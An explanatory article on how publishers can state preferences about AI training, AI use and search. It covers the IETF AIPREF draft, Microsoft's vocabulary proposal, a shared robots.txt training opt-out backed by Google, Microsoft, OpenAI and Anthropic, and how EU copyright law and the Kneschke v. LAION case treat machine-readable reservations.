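- **AI training** is using a page to modify the learned parameters of a generative model, meaning one that produces new text, images or other content. It does not include training models that are used only for other tasks, such as ranking, even if they could generate text.
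- **AI use** is giving a page to a generative model as input, unless the user provided the page directly.
- **Search** is using a page in an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send people to them. A result must link to the original, and any extract must help people judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries don't count as search.

A site can allow or disallow each use, or say nothing about it. If the Gazette wanted to appear in search results and refuse everything else, it would state:

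```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

Here is how those preferences would apply to the flood article:

| What a company does with the article | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a link with an extract | Search | Allowed |
| Writes an AI summary with links | AI use | Refused |
| Trains a model used only to rank search results | Search | Allowed |
| Summarises it for a user who gave the chatbot its address | AI use or no category | Unsettled |

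Showing an extract counts as search even if an AI model chooses the extract, because permission for search includes any processing inside the search application. A summary doesn't count as search even if it has links, so a Google AI Overview would count as AI use, although Google treats AI Overviews as part of Search.

The search category overrides the other two. In the third case, "search=y" therefore allows a company to train even a generative model on the flood article, despite "train-ai=n", as long as the model and its output are used only for the search results. The company could not use that model to write AI summaries. Google told the UK's competition regulator that the models behind its AI answers also help with ranking. Under the draft's wording, training such a shared model on the Gazette's pages would not count as search, so Google would have to leave those pages out or train a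 separate model.

Even if a site refuses AI training and says nothing about search, it has not refused the training of ranking models, because the definition of AI training excludes them. This exclusion depends on how a company uses a model, which can change. According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), some participants feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate text. Most participants preferred a broader definition that covered AI models in general, but the September draft again covers only generative ones. If a company trained a ranking model on the flood article in January and turned it into a chatbot in June, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the article would already have affected the model's parameters.

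In the fourth case, the answer depends on what "directly provided" means. A resident who pastes the article's full text into a chatbot has clearly provided it, so this is not AI use. If the resident pastes only the address, the chatbot's operator has to fetch the page, and the draft leaves open whether the resident has still directly provided the article. If the resident has, none of the three categories covers the fetch, and the Gazette could not use them to refuse it. Some participants at the April meeting worried that people would get around a site's controls this way.

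Perplexity's comparison of its fetcher with a browser raised much the same question. If the resident asks only how many homes flooded and the service picks the article, the draft treats that as AI use.

### Silence, conflicts and typing errors

The draft doesn't specify what a company should do when a site has expressed no preference. If two statements conflict, such as a robots.txt file that allows training and a page header that disallows it, the stricter one normally applies, but a licensing deal can override both.

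If the editors typed "Train-AI=n" with capital letters, the software would reject the whole line, and the Gazette would have no recorded preference for any of the three uses.

### The disagreement over search

Many site owners want their pages in search results but not in any other AI-related product. They worry that an AI answer will replace a visit to their site or misrepresent them. Participants at the April meeting gave the example of "Frankenstein recipes", made-up dishes that an AI product attributes to a real cook or website.

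Search companies reply that they use AI throughout search. At the October 2025 meeting, a search engine representative confirmed that even traditional results depend heavily on training models on indexed pages, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). If a site refused all training, the search engine could not promise to rank its pages properly.

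Publishers see the same fact as a threat. The group's March 2026 minutes record a concern that sites would drop out of search results if they opted out of AI training, which some participants called an imbalance of power (IETF (2026)). Others feared that search companies would train general models on publishers' work and call it search. The requirement that such models serve only search is meant to address both concerns.

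The search companies are right about the technology, since Google used machine learning in its ranking long before AI Overviews. This supports an exception for models that find and rank pages, but it doesn't show that a search engine has to write summaries. The draft treats these functions separately.

The group could not agree on a name for the category, and participants at the October meeting used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder. Some wanted to call it "search" because site owners would understand the word, while others said it would create false certainty because people mean such different things by it.

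### Microsoft's proposal to regulate what people see

In *A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of Content* (2025), Madhavan, Canel and colleagues at Microsoft proposed that preferences about content use should mostly govern what a product displays, not how it works internally. Whether content could be used to train generative models would remain a separate choice.

Their main concession to traditional search was an option called "exact text match", which allowed a product to show text from a page only word for word and with a link to the page. If the Gazette chose this option, Bing could display "60 houses are under water" beside a link to the article. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, could quote the same words with a link but could not rewrite them as "Sixty homes have flooded".

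This kind of rule is easier to check than a rule about training because the Gazette's editors can see Copilot's answers. They still might not know the source of an answer, since Copilot could have taken the figure from the regional site that republished the report.

The proposal works less well for chatbots than for lists of links. A search engine can rank pages with one system and print extracts with another, so the ranking need not affect the wording of the extracts. In a chatbot, what the model reads can shape everything it writes. Suppose Copilot reads in a Gazette article that Mill Street bridge is shut and recommends another route without mentioning the Gazette. The article has determined the answer even though Copilot has displayed none of its text. The proposal did not make clear whether this would be allowed.

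Microsoft runs both a search engine and AI products, so it also has an interest in rules that don't restrict internal processing. Still, it distinguished between the two in a May 2026 blog post, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026). Microsoft wrote that search indexing was built "to help humans decide what to read", whereas grounding "commits to an answer".

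Participants at the October meeting borrowed from Microsoft's idea and sketched a category called "AI output", with search as a narrower category within it. Both included any training needed to produce the output. "AI output" later drew criticism, and the September draft went back to a category based on what goes into a generative model. The definition of search kept the link requirement and the freedom to process pages internally, but not the word-for-word requirement, which about three-quarters of those polled in April voted to drop so that a search engine could translate an extract or read it aloud.

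### One line for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a much smaller proposal to the working group that covers only training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it, and Kelley wrote that Anthropic had already started work on it, Rijo reports.

A site states its preference in an ordinary robots.txt group, but with the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. This is the example from Kelley's draft:

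```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The group opts the whole site out of AI training except the press kit. Paths work as they do for crawlers, so the longest matching rule applies. In this group, however, Allow means the site owner favours training on those pages, rather than having no stated preference.

Rules in the wildcard group don't express the shared preference about training, so the Gazette would not have expressed one even if it had used that group to tell every crawler to stay out of its whole site. Kelley points out that a robots.txt file without a group for the shared opt-out's name doesn't express one either, so no file written before the proposal contains such a preference. In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Sasson (2026) therefore advises site owners to add the new group but keep their existing rules for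 GPTBot and other crawlers, because none of the companies yet honours the shared group.

The working group already had a similar method. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, give this example:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the wildcard group does contain the preference, on a new kind of line. Existing software often discards lines it doesn't recognise, as Google's does. Kelley's version adds a name but no new kind of line, so the same software can look up the group as if it were for another crawler. Companies still have to change their training systems to act on the preference.

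The shared opt-out does not stop crawling. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) describes it as a signal that "blocks scraping for AI training", but a company could follow it and still fetch every page. A site that wants to save bandwidth needs a rule against the crawler or a block at the server.

### How the four companies differ

| Company | Start | What the shared opt-out covers | How a site refuses AI answers |
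|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini and Vertex AI | Search Console setting for AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | Separate grounding preference |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training | Rules for its search crawler, and a server block for ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | No date | Training | Rules for its search crawler and Claude-User |

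Google's version is the broadest. If a site uses the shared opt-out and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as blocked, which also covers grounding in Gemini. By refusing "AI training", the Gazette could therefore disappear from Gemini's grounded answers, even though the working group's draft classes grounding as AI use.

Microsoft lets sites choose separately whether their content can be used for AI training and for grounding AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives the example of a publisher that refuses training but still lets Copilot cite its articles. The grounding preference applies to individual pages, and grounding is allowed by default. A middle setting, DisallowExtended, permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, a grounding service Microsoft sells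 to other businesses. None of these choices affects ordinary Bing rankings. A site can also set a training preference on a single page, which overrides robots.txt for that page.

OpenAI is keeping its existing crawler controls. It hasn't said what happens if a site refuses training through the shared opt-out but allows GPTBot, so the Gazette should make the two rules agree.

### The end of Microsoft's older tags

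Microsoft is also retiring NoArchive and NoCache as ways to limit AI uses. NoArchive is the tag that Blake Field left out before suing Google over its cached copies.

The change could catch site owners unprepared. On 15 December 2026, Microsoft will open a temporary grounding control to sites that still use the old tags on that date. Microsoft will stop treating those tags as AI restrictions on 1 March 2027, and the temporary control will expire on 30 September 2027.

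The old tags can stop working even earlier, because Microsoft will ignore them across a whole site once it detects a new training or grounding preference there, according to Sasson. Suppose the Gazette has NoArchive on 5,000 articles and adds the new grounding preference to 100 of them. The other 4,900 would lose their protection, and Microsoft could use them for grounding. Adding only the shared training opt-out might have the same effect, since that is also a new preference. The editors should record the temporary grounding choice first, then convert all the pages together.

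### The case for a simple signal

The companies mainly argue that a shared opt-out saves site owners work. OpenAI says that operators previously had to identify individual crawlers and keep separate rules for every provider. A small newspaper can realistically maintain three lines of robots.txt, but keeping track of 63 crawler names takes much more work. The working group also came closer to agreement on the definition of training than on the rest of its vocabulary, so the companies could act on that definition without waiting for the other terms.

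Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, accepts in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the opt-out is useful but objects to what it omits. Cooper points out that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, could have offered sites an equally simple way to allow search but refuse AI training, using the definition of search in the group's own draft.

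The value of a search preference would lie in the limits that come with it, because a site can already refuse training through the shared opt-out without being removed from Google or Bing. If the Gazette allowed "search" as the draft defines it and refused AI use, a company that agreed to follow the definitions could not treat an AI summary as search. It would also have to keep any model it trained under the search permission out of its other products. The October announcements contain no such commitment.

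Cooper also objects that publishers now worry more about inference, when a model answers questions, than about training. At the April meeting, some participants cited data showing that crawling for retrieval was replacing traditional search traffic. EDRLab, which develops standards and software for digital reading, complains that the group has spent so much time on search while setting aside what EDRLab considers the more important question of pages used as AI input. Cooper would like progress on both, but they depend on each other, since a rule for AI answers has to distinguish an answer from a search result.

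Kelley's proposal has no official standing at the IETF, where people submit more than 1,000 individual drafts a year. It could still become the standard in practice if most sites adopt it. The proposal relies on a definition of AI training that the working group may change, so site owners can't yet be sure exactly what the opt-out will cover.

### What an opt-out means in EU law

In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, to copy it for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use in an appropriate way. For material that is publicly available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Publishers cannot opt out of the separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations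 and cultural institutions.

Advocate General Szpunar thinks the data-mining exception generally covers AI training. If the EU's Court of Justice agrees, a developer could train on the flood article without permission unless the Gazette had reserved its rights. Failing to reserve rights would matter much more than it does in the United States, where judges decide fair use case by case.

The shared opt-out is machine-readable and specific about the use it excludes, so it should work well as a reservation against generative AI training. Article 4 is broader because it covers text and data mining, which also includes other automated analysis. At a June 2025 meeting, one participant argued that EU copyright holders needed a broad category equivalent to the one in EU law, according to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025). The September 2026 draft has no such category, so a publisher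 that wants to reserve all text and data mining would need a broader statement as well.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4. The Act's transparency and enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet this duty. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable protocols, such as those adopted by standards bodies or widely used by rightsholders. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The code also encourages companies that run search engines to make sure that a site's refusal of training does not directly harm its search indexing.

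The four companies' announcements therefore carry weight in Europe even though they are voluntary. The companies have said publicly that they can read the shared opt-out, so they would find it hard to argue later that it was too obscure to count. But courts still have to decide whether a particular act of training infringed copyright, because neither the code nor the AI Act settles that.

### LAION and the meaning of machine-readable

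The best-known European case on such reservations is *Kneschke v. LAION*, from Germany. LAION, a non-profit, published a free dataset of nearly six billion links to online images, each with a text description. Developers used it to train image generators. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check whether the descriptions matched them. One of the images was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, and LAION downloaded it from a photo agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

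The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research, so it didn't need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation under Article 4. The judges suggested that the terms might qualify, because modern AI can interpret ordinary language. That reading would help publishers a great deal, since a sentence in a site's terms could then bind every AI developer.

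In December 2025, the Hamburg appeals court also ruled for LAION but took a stricter view of reservations. It held that the general data-mining exception covered the download too. The agency's terms did not prevent this, because Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably read and act on them in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

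Under the appeals court's reasoning, a reservation has to suit the technology in use when someone copies the work. The same terms might therefore be enough in 2026, now that language models can read them. Relying on this would be an unnecessary risk for the Gazette, because a crawler can process a robots.txt group much more easily than a page of legal terms.

The opt-out also has limits in this case. A research organisation that meets the conditions of Article 3 could copy the flood article regardless of the Gazette's robots.txt, but a company that later copied the article for commercial training would need its own legal basis. The shared opt-out, like a rule against CCBot, does not cover the copy on the regional news site.
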